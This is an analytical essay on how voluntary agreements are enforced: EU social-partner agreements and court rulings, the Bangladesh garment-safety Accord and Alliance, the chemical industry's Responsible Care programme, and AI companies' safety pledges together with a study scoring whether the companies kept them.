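Marginson and Keune reply that the industry committees did not follow this pattern. They count six sectoral agreements of each kind by 2011, and two of the most recent, on maritime labour and hospital injuries, became directives. Even the economy-wide dialogue produced another directive, when the social partners revised the parental leave agreement in 2009.

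Their figure of six directives includes the doubtful 1998 railway agreement, which their 2011 draft had left out. Removing it makes little difference to their main point, because binding agreements clearly continued. The claim that there was no shift at all is harder to accept. Every sectoral agreement on their list from before 2002 was binding, but from 2002 to 2011 the committees made six autonomous agreements as well as three binding ones.

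There are so few cases that one or two agreements can change the overall pattern, and past forecasts have been unreliable. Smismans wrote in 2008 that the social partners had stopped signing agreements to be made into law, because the EU's newer members saw little value in more social legislation and the threat of it had faded. The hospital agreement came a year later. Keller and Weber expected no substantial binding results in the foreseeable future, yet the Commission's total has since reached eight.

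Marginson and Keune also question whether autonomous agreements make the social partners more independent. Without a directive, signatories no longer need the Commission and the Council, but they need their national members, and sometimes national governments, to carry out the text. By 2011 the social partners in Bulgaria, Estonia, Lithuania and Malta had not reported on how they were carrying out the economy-wide agreements on telework or work-related stress. The risk that an agreement will not be carried out gives employers that worry about being undercut a reason to prefer a directive, and those that hope to change nothing a reason to prefer an autonomous agreement.

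## What happens when social-dialogue agreements are to become law

A European agreement can still fail after both sides have signed it. The Commission has declined to propose a signed agreement as law, and national members have neglected an autonomous agreement that they never wanted.

### A directive on needle injuries

The hospital agreement of July 2009 became law within a year. The Commission proposed it as a directive in October, and the Council adopted it the following May. Jean-Paul Tricart, who ran the Commission's social dialogue unit at the time, recalls in *Legislative implementation of European social partner agreements* (2019) that the Commission did not assess the agreement's costs and benefits, partly because the employers and workers affected had negotiated it themselves.

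The directive covers needles, scalpels and other sharp instruments in hospitals and other healthcare workplaces. Employers have to assess the risk of injury. If they find a risk, they must stop using sharps unnecessarily, arrange safe disposal and provide instruments with built-in protection, such as needles that retract after use. They must also train staff and follow up injuries. The directive bans putting the cap back on a used needle, a common cause of injury.

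Member states had until 11 May 2013 to write these rules into national law and set penalties. No employers' organisation could keep the rules out of its country altogether, but member states kept some room for interpretation. British regulations, for example, require safer instruments only "so far as is reasonably practicable".

The effect on injuries is harder to establish. Germany and several Spanish regions already required safer instruments, and every member state had the same deadline, so there is no obvious comparison group of hospitals. Staff also leave many injuries unreported, and the directive encourages reporting, so recorded injuries can rise even as actual injuries fall. If staff at a hospital suffer 100 injuries a year and report 40% of them, the hospital records 40. If injuries then fall to 70 and reporting rises to 80%, it records 56.

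### Telework and stress

The 2002 telework agreement makes telework voluntary for both sides, gives teleworkers the same rights as their colleagues and generally makes the employer responsible for equipment. The 2004 agreement on work-related stress calls for employers to identify stress problems and prevent or reduce them, but does not specify how. National members chose how to carry out both agreements. The table gives examples from Marginson and Keune, with the likely reach of each method.

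| Method | Telework | Stress | Employers bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland | Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland | All those the law covers |
| National agreement that the government extends to non-signatories | Belgium, France | Belgium, France, Romania | Most private employers |
| Industry agreements | Denmark | – | Those in industries that adopt the terms |
| Joint recommendations to negotiators | Finland, Spain | Finland, Spain | None until negotiators act |
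| Guidelines or codes | Sweden, UK | Sweden, UK | None |

The number of countries that carried out an agreement is a poor measure of its coverage. Poland and the UK both acted on the telework agreement, but the Polish rules applied to employers in general, while the British ones were not binding on anyone.

Marginson and Keune point out that national employers' organisations that were reluctant to give a mandate for talks in Brussels can still frustrate an autonomous agreement when it is implemented at home. In Britain the main union confederation, the TUC, proposed a national agreement across all industries. The main employers' confederation, the CBI, objected that Britain had no tradition of such agreements, and the TUC was too weak to insist. The two sides instead issued advisory guidelines, which Britain had no tradition of either, so custom alone can't explain the choice.

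A European agreement can have patchy results even when nobody obstructs it. In Denmark, Germany and Sweden, industry-level organisations do most of the bargaining, and the national confederations responsible for a European agreement may lack the authority to conclude a collective agreement. The Danish confederations eventually recommended that their industry members negotiate on telework, but only after arguing over whether to do so.

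The stress agreement has not ended demands for a law. More than two decades later, EU law still has no specific requirement to prevent psychosocial risks, which include stress, and national rules differ widely, according to *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). In April 2026 BusinessEurope, the main European employers' confederation, urged the Parliament's employment committee to reject proposals for legislation in a report on the subject, according to Agence Europe's *BusinessEurope calls on European Parliament to reject legislation on stress at work*. The committee has since adopted the report, which calls for binding rules.

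Employers can also use an autonomous agreement as an argument against legislation. BusinessEurope's *First-stage social partner consultation on right to disconnect* (2024) urged the Commission not to legislate on telework, arguing that the 2002 agreement already covered the subject and that a law would weaken the role of such agreements. This gives employers a reason to sign an autonomous agreement even if they expect some national members to do very little to implement it.

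### The digitalisation agreement

In 2020 the European employers' and union confederations signed another autonomous agreement, on digitalisation. It covers skills and job security, staying connected outside working hours, artificial intelligence and surveillance. Under the AI clauses, humans should remain in control of AI systems at work, and employers should assess the risks of using them. Employers should also tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal, and an affected worker can ask for a human to intervene.

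*Implementing the European Social Partners Framework Agreement* (Purificato and Senatori, 2024) cites a first joint report on how the signatories' members have carried out the agreement. The signatories now disagree about whether the agreement is enough. BusinessEurope (2025) considers it a valid basis for practices in particular industries and companies. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants a directive on AI at work based on the agreement's principle of human control (ETUC, *2026 test year for Commission*).

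The tools the agreement was meant to govern are already common. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* reports an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% listed performance monitoring as a current use. These figures do not show how many employers follow the agreement. The article also describes an experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains from AI. If that holds more widely, employers could follow at least some of the agreement with little loss of productivity, and the lack of penalties would matter less. But the article calls for binding rules, on the grounds that consultation shortly before a system is installed gives workers no real influence.

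### Two agreements the Commission would not propose

In spring 2012, employers and unions in inland waterways, sea fishing and hairdressing each concluded an agreement and asked for it to become law. The hairdressing agreement dealt mainly with the skin and lung diseases that affect salon workers, many of them young women. A few days before the signing, British newspapers and politicians began a campaign to ridicule it. About ten governments wrote to the Commission to support the British position, and the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, repeatedly referred to the newspapers' version of the agreement.

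Tricart links the campaign to a larger dispute over working time. European employers and unions were also negotiating an agreement on that subject, and it might have ended the opt-out that Britain valued from the 48-hour week. Ministers adopt such agreements by qualified majority, so Britain could not have blocked one alone. Discrediting the whole procedure would have helped Britain find allies.

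The hairdressing agreement had weaknesses. Some clauses repeated existing EU law, and others dealt with risks no greater in salons than in other workplaces. The Commission began requiring an assessment of each agreement's costs and benefits, but never finished the one for hairdressing. It announced that it would not propose the agreement before its term ended. It did propose the other two, which fitted its own plans. The fishing agreement helped to carry out an international convention that the Commission wanted member states to ratify, and the Commission's transport department supported the inland waterways agreement.

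The hairdressing organisations revised their agreement in 2016 but still did not get a directive. By then the Commission also had a request from employers and unions in central government, who had agreed in December 2015 on staff rights to be informed and consulted, for example about restructuring. The Commission had itself consulted them on the subject, but according to Tricart it largely neglected their agreement for 18 months.

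In January 2018 the Commission asked both groups to withdraw their requests and carry out the agreements themselves, with EU financial support. The hairdressing organisations agreed to discuss a plan. The central-government organisations refused, and in March the Commission formally declined to propose their agreement as law. It argued that member states were responsible for organising their own administrations and that many already had rules on consultation.

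The employers in these two cases had signed the agreements and asked for directives, so legal force did not deter them. Resistance came from the Commission and some governments. Tricart infers that the Commission objected less to the content than to making it law. He was closely involved in these events and now writes for a trade union research institute, so he is not a neutral witness. But the Commission's offer to help pay for voluntary versions supports his interpretation.

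### The court case

EPSU, the European federation of public service unions, challenged the Commission's refusal in court. It had signed the central-government agreement through a joint union delegation. The EU treaty provides that agreements "shall be implemented" by a Council decision if both sides ask for one. EPSU argued that the Commission could check only whether the signatories were representative and the agreement was lawful, and that it had to send the agreement to the Council if both conditions were met.

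The EU's General Court rejected this argument in October 2019, and the Court of Justice dismissed EPSU's appeal in September 2021. The judges held that "shall be implemented" does not oblige the Commission to make a proposal. The Commission must promote the EU's general interest, so it may also consider whether a law would be politically, economically and socially appropriate. Courts review such a decision only narrowly, for example by checking that the Commission gave reasons and did not make an obvious error.

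The ruling left the social partners with much less power than some lawyers had thought they had. Wolters Kluwer's *Stagnation in social dialogue* reports that the labour lawyer Roger Blanpain had said they had a "right of the firstborn" to create EU law. After the ruling, they could ask for a directive but could not insist that ministers vote on one.

This uncertainty makes a binding agreement less valuable to those who want it. Suppose a union must give up something worth 3 to get a rule that is worth 6 as a directive but only 1 if national members carry it out themselves. The union gains 3 if the Commission is certain to propose the directive, but does better not to sign if the chance is less than 40%. Employers who want a law to bind their competitors face a similar calculation. Employers who dislike the rule might sign more readily, because it may never apply to them.

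The Commission also became much slower to deal with requests, taking two or three years instead of the earlier two to nine months, according to Tricart. He counts eight sectoral agreements that had become law by 2019, and Pochet's total was still eight in 2024. The risk of refusal did not necessarily cause this pause. Tricart argues that employers had little reason to negotiate anyway, because the Commission had shown little interest in new social laws for several years.

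Attempts to negotiate binding texts continued after the court case. In October 2022, the central-government organisations signed another agreement, on digitalisation, and again asked for a directive. The directive would have covered nine million employees, according to Social Europe's *Just a matter of time*, but the Commission put the request on hold because the cross-industry organisations were negotiating on some of the same issues. In October 2025, almost two years after those talks failed, ETUC (2025) noted that the Commission had started a legal assessment of the agreement.

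### The telework talks of 2022 and 2023

The cross-industry talks had begun with a joint work programme that ETUC signed on 28 June 2022 with BusinessEurope, SMEunited, which represents small firms, and SGI Europe, which represents public-service employers. They undertook to negotiate a legally binding agreement on telework and the *right to disconnect*, which allows workers to ignore work messages outside their working hours, according to Agence Europe's *European social partners commit to a binding agreement on right to disconnect*. Twenty years earlier, employers had refused to make the telework agreement binding.

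The negotiators held 15 full meetings from October 2022. Eurocadres, a union federation for professionals and managers that took part, says in its statement *Employers abandon talks* that BusinessEurope and SMEunited walked out on 9 November 2023. The talks formally ended on 27 November.

The two sides disagree about whether they had a finished text. ETUC refers to a "negotiated agreement" that the employers refused to put forward for adoption, while BusinessEurope says the talks ended "without agreement on a text". Eurocadres complains that the two employers' organisations never explained why they could not ballot their members on the final compromise. SGI Europe's *EU Social Dialogue* (2023) supports part of the union account, since the third employers' organisation was ready to put the proposal to a vote of its decision-making bodies.

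BusinessEurope accepted a share of the responsibility for the failure of the negotiations. Its social affairs director told Agence Europe that it had wanted an agreement "that would work for all companies, of all sizes" (*BusinessEurope accepts share of responsibility for failure of negotiations*, 2023). EUROGIP's *Teleworking and the right to disconnect* (2023) says the employers reportedly cited differences between national laws. Social Europe's *Calling time on 24/7 work connectivity* attributes the failure to a lack of unanimity among the employers.

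Nordic Labour Journal's *European Commission* gives another version, in which members did vote and some employers' organisations rejected the agreement. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise voted in favour because it considered the text a workable compromise. Such a vote conflicts with the Eurocadres account, unless it was an internal one on whether to put the text forward. Either way, the talks broke down over whether employers' organisations would approve the compromise their negotiators had reached.

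### Why the employers withdrew

The plan for a directive probably made that approval harder to get. Suppose six of ten national employers' organisations support a text and four oppose it. If the agreement is autonomous, the four can let it pass and then do nothing, so it takes effect in six countries. A directive would apply in all ten, so the four have to stop it before it is signed. If approval must be unanimous, they can do so, and the text then applies nowhere. Aiming for a directive would then widen coverage on average only if the chance of winning over all four were above 60%.

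The agreement's contents must have mattered as well as its legal force, especially to organisations that worried about small firms or about conflicts with their national laws. BusinessEurope and SMEunited had known since June 2022 that the agreement was supposed to become law, and they still negotiated for more than a year. SGI Europe and the Swedish employers were prepared to continue with that plan.

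The threat of legislation was also weak. In 2021 the European Parliament had called for rules on the right to disconnect, but it can't propose a directive itself, and it faced elections in June 2024. Eurocadres accused some employers' groups of delaying the talks until hardly any time was left to finish a text under the existing Commission. Employers who rejected the compromise in November 2023 could therefore expect to keep the existing rules for some time. An autonomous agreement might have been easier to conclude, but employers already had one on telework and had little need for another.

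### Waiting for a law

The Commission responded by consulting both sides on a law in April 2024 and again in July 2025. BusinessEurope replied in 2024 that existing laws already covered most of the issues. It also warned that more enforcement could lead companies to offer less telework, for fear of inspections and court cases. This worry differs from the deterrent effect on signatories, because employers choose whether to offer telework. If the warning is right, a stricter law could protect each teleworker better but leave fewer people able to telework.

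In October 2025 BusinessEurope again opposed new legislation, but this time said it was "eager to discuss" the possibility of negotiating an agreement. But it did not say that the agreement should become a directive, and the treaty article it cited also allows autonomous agreements. BusinessEurope may have wanted to replace a possible law with a voluntary text.

ETUC refused to reopen the talks and asked for a legislative proposal without delay. After 13 months of negotiations, the employers' negotiators had failed to get their own organisations' approval, so unions had reason to doubt that a new compromise would be approved. New talks could also have given the Commission a reason to suspend its own plans. The threat of legislation can therefore make employers more willing to negotiate but unions less willing, because unions may expect more from the law than from an agreement.

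ETUC does not yet have its law. The Commission left a telework directive out of its 2026 work programme, as ETUC noted at the time, and has been preparing a broader Quality Jobs Act instead. Its latest consultation on the act ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026 and covered AI at work, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The right to disconnect was not one of the five headings, although Angene (2026), in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, expected the findings of the telework consultation to feed into the act.

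Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's employment chief, hoped that the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, Social Europe reported. According to EFBWW, the European federation of building and wood workers, the Commission had still not published the proposal on 1 December 2026, when 800 workers demonstrated outside its headquarters for stricter rules on subcontracting. Even after publication, the Parliament and the Council would have to agree on the law before it could bind any employer.

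## Industry safety programmes with contracts, audits and expulsion

Contracts and the threat of expulsion can make a safety promise enforceable without a new law. Clothing and chemical companies have each tried stronger and weaker arrangements, so different levels of enforcement can be compared within the same industry.

### Two programmes for Bangladesh's garment factories

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. In July a group of North American companies, including Walmart, Gap and Target, launched a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Both programmes inspected the factories that supplied their members and expected factory owners to repair the faults. They differed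 mainly in what could happen to a brand that broke its promises.

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, 2013) was a five-year contract between brands and unions. A union that thought a brand was breaking the contract could complain to a steering committee, where unions held half the members' seats. If that did not settle the matter, either side could demand binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

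Only companies signed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement*. They agreed to have every factory that supplied them inspected by 10 July 2014 and not to buy from any factory they judged unsafe. Each member chose its inspectors from an approved list and decided how to treat a factory that the inspectors found to be at risk. The agreement gave outsiders no rights. Members waived all claims against one another and left enforcement to the Alliance's own procedures.

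| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Brands and unions | Companies only |
| Highest yearly fee | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Paying for repairs | Brands must make sure that factories can afford them | Members may offer loans |
| Who can bring a claim | Unions and brands | No outsider, and members waive their claims |
| Leaving | Brands commit for five years | Exit fee, unless the company stops buying from Bangladesh |

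Alliance members accepted one real penalty, a fee for leaving. A company that bought more than $250 million of clothes a year from Bangladesh owed $5 million over five years, with two of the five payments due at the start. If it resigned in its first year, it still owed the remaining $3 million. After two years, the exit fee fell to one year's dues. But no union could make a member pay for failing to get a dangerous factory repaired. The Worker Rights Consortium, an American labour rights group that supported the Accord, rejected the Alliance for this reason in its *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (2019), arguing that worker representatives needed legal power to enforce a safety programme.

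When a factory closed for repairs, the Accord provided for workers' pay to continue. The Alliance instead set aside 10% of its $42 million fund for workers who lost work, according to Lincoln Daily News (2013).

### Which companies joined

The Accord, which was enforceable, attracted far more companies than the Alliance. It had 75 signatories by July 2013, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major US names missing as retailers sign deal to improve Bangladesh safety*, and 220 brands by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The Alliance began with 17 members from two countries, while the Accord's members came from more than fifteen, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Comparison*. A year after the Rana Plaza collapse, the Alliance consisted of Walmart, Gap and 20 other companies, according to EHS Today's *One year later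 Rana Plaza responses highlight differences*.

That growth is more consistent with the assurance argument than with free-riding. But campaigners were throughout pressing brands to sign, so rising pressure could also have produced it.

Among American retailers, however, the weaker programme was clearly more popular. Only three of the Accord's first 75 signatories came from this group. European companies were more used to dealing with unions, and unions and campaigners in their home markets were pushing for the Accord. The Accord's larger total may therefore reflect where clothing companies are based more than their views on arbitration. Still, the totals show that a binding contract can attract a large membership.

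### Testing the legal explanation

American companies usually explained their refusal to sign the Accord by citing the risk of lawsuits in American courts. In May 2013 Gap's chief executive told shareholders that the legal risk was perhaps greater in the United States than in Europe, according to *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers’ Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord*, a report from the footwear trade association FDRA. At the Alliance's launch, a company officer said the Accord would have exposed its members to "potentially unlimited legal liability", Inter Press Service reported.

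This worry had some basis, because the Accord capped a brand's yearly fee but not what it might have to spend to make repairs affordable. American companies also had reason to fear lawsuits on behalf of large groups of injured workers.

However, other American companies signed under the same laws. In testimony to the US Senate, Scott Nova, the head of the Worker Rights Consortium, named several, including PVH (which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger), Abercrombie & Fitch, American Eagle Outfitters, Fruit of the Loom and Knights Apparel. PVH had committed to an earlier version of the agreement in March 2012, more than a year before the collapse. American law therefore did not make signing impossible, though companies that bought more from Bangladesh may have had more to lose. Some signatories may also have had more to gain. Knights Apparel was the largest producer of clothes with university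 logos, and students have often campaigned about how such clothes are made.

Gap's objection also predated the disaster. The company helped draft the earlier version in 2011, then announced in October 2012 that it would run its own programme instead, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. Gap refused to sign the final Accord because courts could enforce it, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Historic Safety Accord Holds Companies Responsible for Contractors’ Working Conditions*. Both organisations campaigned for the Accord, but their account of Gap's reason matches what its chief executive said.

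If lawsuits by workers had been the only problem, one sentence in the Accord could have ruled them out while preserving arbitration between brands and unions. The Alliance's agreement has a similar sentence excluding outsiders' claims. The American companies instead built a programme that no union signed. The National Retail Federation, their main trade association, dismissed the Accord as a narrow "special interest" initiative, which sounds more like an objection to unions than to courts.

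Legal exposure was probably a real reason, but not a sufficient one. It is hard to separate from dislike of unions, because the unions were the ones who could take a brand to arbitration. A binding contract with an insurance company, for example, might have met less resistance.

### Arbitration and repairs

The unions IndustriALL and UNI used their power to bring claims twice, both times in 2016, at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused two brands, whose names remained confidential, of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time and of doing too little to make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled before a final ruling. The second settlement, in January 2018, was for $2.3 million, more than four times the highest yearly fee. Of this, $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories.

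The unions brought two arbitration cases in five years, in a programme with more than 200 brands. The threat of arbitration may have made most brands comply, or cases may have been too slow and costly for the unions to bring more. The brands in the two cases stayed anonymous, so they paid money but suffered little damage to their reputations.

Repair rates do not show a clear advantage for the Accord. By the end of 2018, each programme reported that its factories had completed about 90% of the repairs required after the first inspections. The figures are not fully comparable, because each programme used its own list of factories and could drop those that refused to cooperate. Many factories also supplied members of both programmes, so repairs that Accord brands demanded could improve the Alliance's figures.

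The similar results are less surprising given that a factory owner who refused to make repairs could lose orders under either programme. Only the penalties for brands differed, and a brand that already wanted safer suppliers could achieve a lot without them. The Accord's stronger penalties mattered most for brands that would otherwise have neglected repairs, and an average across all factories provides little information about those brands.

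### The Accord's successors

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, when its five-year term was over. The Accord's members have renewed their contract several times and extended it to Pakistan.

| Date | Agreement | Brands |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, at the start | Bangladesh Accord | 40 |
| July 2015 | Bangladesh Accord | 220 |
| 2018 | Transition Accord | Over 190 |
| 2021–2022, first year | International Accord | Over 175 |
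| September 2026 | International Accord, renewed in 2023 | 300 |

Brands must sign again at each renewal, so membership starts low and recovers. Ndure (2023) reported in *International Accord momentum builds as brands sign longest commitment to date* that 56 brands had signed the 2023 agreement six weeks after it took effect. The International Accord announced in September 2026 that the current 300 brands come from 26 countries and buy from more than 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers. That number of brands is a record, but the 2015 figure covered only Bangladesh, so it could not have included brands that buy only from Pakistan.

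Brands have kept signing even though the commitment has become longer. The 2023 agreement runs for three years and then renews automatically for another three. Since 2020, a Bangladeshi body that includes factory owners as well as brands and unions has carried out the inspections in Bangladesh, but the contract between brands and unions remains legally binding.

Some large companies still stay out. Campaigners criticised IKEA and Decathlon in December 2023 for not signing, according to Textile Insights. The International Accord's *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements* reports that more than 100 brands renewed the separate agreement for Pakistan from January 2026. But four brands that buy there, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they did not intend to sign, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*. A company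 that shares a factory with signatories can free-ride, because it gets a safer supplier without paying the Accord's fees. A company may also stay out because it prefers its own inspections.

### A chemical programme that expelled nobody

The American chemical industry started with a much weaker arrangement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and trust in the industry fell. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created *Responsible Care*, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and checking distributors, but members set their own targets and graded their own progress. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could arguably comply with a trivial cut, such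 as using less office paper.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked. It followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the federal government. It weighted the emissions by toxicity and scored each plant by how far they were above or below the level expected for its size and line of business.

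Members were dirtier than outsiders on this measure. The published correlations imply an average gap of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Members were also larger, better known and more likely to work in the dirtier parts of the industry.

This result is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it seems, though researchers often cite it for that purpose. The association dates from 1872 but made Responsible Care a condition of membership only in late 1989, so most of the 130 firms that King and Lenox counted as participants in 1990 had presumably joined for other reasons, such as lobbying. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They too were dirtier than outsiders, but the relationship was weaker. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into the programme, and no sign that clean members were leaving to protect their reputations.

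The results on later conduct are more damaging to the programme. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. But after accounting for size and other differences, outsiders' yearly reductions were about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than before, while members' were only about 2 points larger. On the plant scores, members' performance worsened relative to outsiders' by roughly 6% of a standard deviation each year.

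That last gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox accounted for fixed differences between firms. The data therefore give no sign that membership helped, but they don't firmly establish that it did harm. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have improved non-members' performance by drawing attention to them. They also consider whether members reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The programme also covers more than toxic emissions. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes interviews at 16 mid-sized companies, all of which said they now demanded much more of their distributors.

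### Associations that expelled members

Trade associations have few penalties to choose from. Fines can break competition law, which restricts how rivals may punish one another, so the main sanction is expulsion. Expelling a member costs the association that member's dues.

The chemical manufacturers preferred persuasion. In 1996 their board began giving a committee the names of members falling behind, and board members and staff then urged those companies to do more. According to Nash, some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, although the association maintained that it had never expelled anyone. Even mild pressure can apparently drive some members out. Whether that hurts a safety programme depends on who leaves, and here it seems to have been the companies doing least.

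Chemical distributors, which store and deliver the manufacturers' products, had a tougher association. In 1992 it suspended several companies for missing a deadline to assess themselves; all later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that would not send their environmental policies to an outside checker. After it made on-site audits compulsory in 1998, it expelled nine more for refusing to be audited. Members that failed an audit had a year to correct the problems and then had to pay for another audit.

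Distributors had asked for this stricter system themselves. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, so a distributor might face a different audit from each supplier, and a single compulsory audit could replace them. The association's penalties therefore enforced a system that members wanted, and a distributor that refused an audit could lose its suppliers as well as its membership. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the firms they trade with. Clothing brands had the same kind of power over factories in Bangladesh.

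*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises Lenox and Nash's comparison of four association programmes, which covered more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting poor performers had a history of expelling members who did not comply, and the less successful programmes had no such history.

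Signalling theory predicts this, but the sample, though it included many firms, covered only four programmes, which also differed in their customers, their costs and how much their industries polluted. Lenox presents the role of expulsion as speculation. Cleaner members might also make expulsion possible, because an association can realistically expel the few that fail only when most members already comply.

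Expelling a distributor also does not necessarily reduce total pollution, because the distributor can keep trading if it finds suppliers willing to sell to it.

### Compulsory audits

The chemical manufacturers eventually adopted outside checks too. In 2002 they announced a new version of Responsible Care. From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an independent auditor, with the first audits due by the end of 2007. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later wrote that his research with Lenox had helped the programme "achieve its promise".

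The available studies do not support that optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, and tried to correct for firms' choice to join. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) applied a similar method to 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents, although serious accidents are so rare that a moderate improvement would be hard to detect.

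The auditors' task may explain much of this. They checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but no standard limited how much it could pollute. A company could emit as much as before and keep its certificate. Most of the code they checked had also become a legal requirement. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to a 2013 draft of a study by Vidovic and colleagues.

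Timing could also hide a real effect of the audits. Members knew from 2002 that audits were coming, so some may have made improvements before 2005, which would count towards the "before" period. The association also replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme, as its vice-president explained in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). With so many changes in a few years, even a clear fall in emissions would have been hard to attribute to the audits.

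Evidence is more encouraging for ISO 14001, an audited international standard for environmental management on which the new Responsible Care audits were modelled. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which certified plants cut pollution more than others. But most companies seek certification by choice or because customers such as Ford and General Motors insist on it, so the certified plants may already have been more willing to improve.

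Most of the evidence on departures predates certification. Counting members after 2005 would not show how many left because of the auditors, since mergers and closures also change an association's size.

Nearly 1,200 plants now undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). Since 2017, members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45%, but their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. The number of plants reporting those pollutants rose by 14%, so emissions per reporting plant fell by about 11%. Without figures for non-members, it is unclear whether the programme caused either change.

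King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association that American nuclear companies formed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which could then inspect the plant. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. A company that resigned from the institute would still have answered to the regulator.

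## AI safety pledges backed only by reputation

The American nuclear institute could pass its findings to a regulator with the power to close a plant. No regulator had comparable power over AI developers when they made their three best-known safety pledges, to the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024 and to the White House again in September 2026.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
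|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16, in three rounds | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Some that did not sign | xAI | Apple, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Microsoft, Amazon, Apple |
| Main promise | Test models, secure them and inform the public | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks are too high | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | None at first |
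| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

The newest pledge has the fewest signatories, although it has no more legal force than the other two.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The announcements named only companies that had agreed, so they can't show how many declined.

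The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous flaws (*red-teaming*), and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They promised to protect their *model weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

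The July text covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model already released, so it would not have applied to a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model. Both were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how far the companies had kept their commitments. The White House had not said what would count as keeping them, so the researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator is whether the company has a programme for detecting employees who might steal its model weights. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published documents, up to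 the end of 2024, showed it had met. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Random scoring would have produced agreement on about half, so the commitments evidently left a lot of room for interpretation. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms can hide the sexual exploitation of children.

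The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Scores also differed widely between commitments. Companies averaged 17% on securing model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 84%. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

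### Disclosure and conduct

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. These are nearly the same finding, because all six forum members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Signing early therefore doesn't seem to have made much difference by itself.

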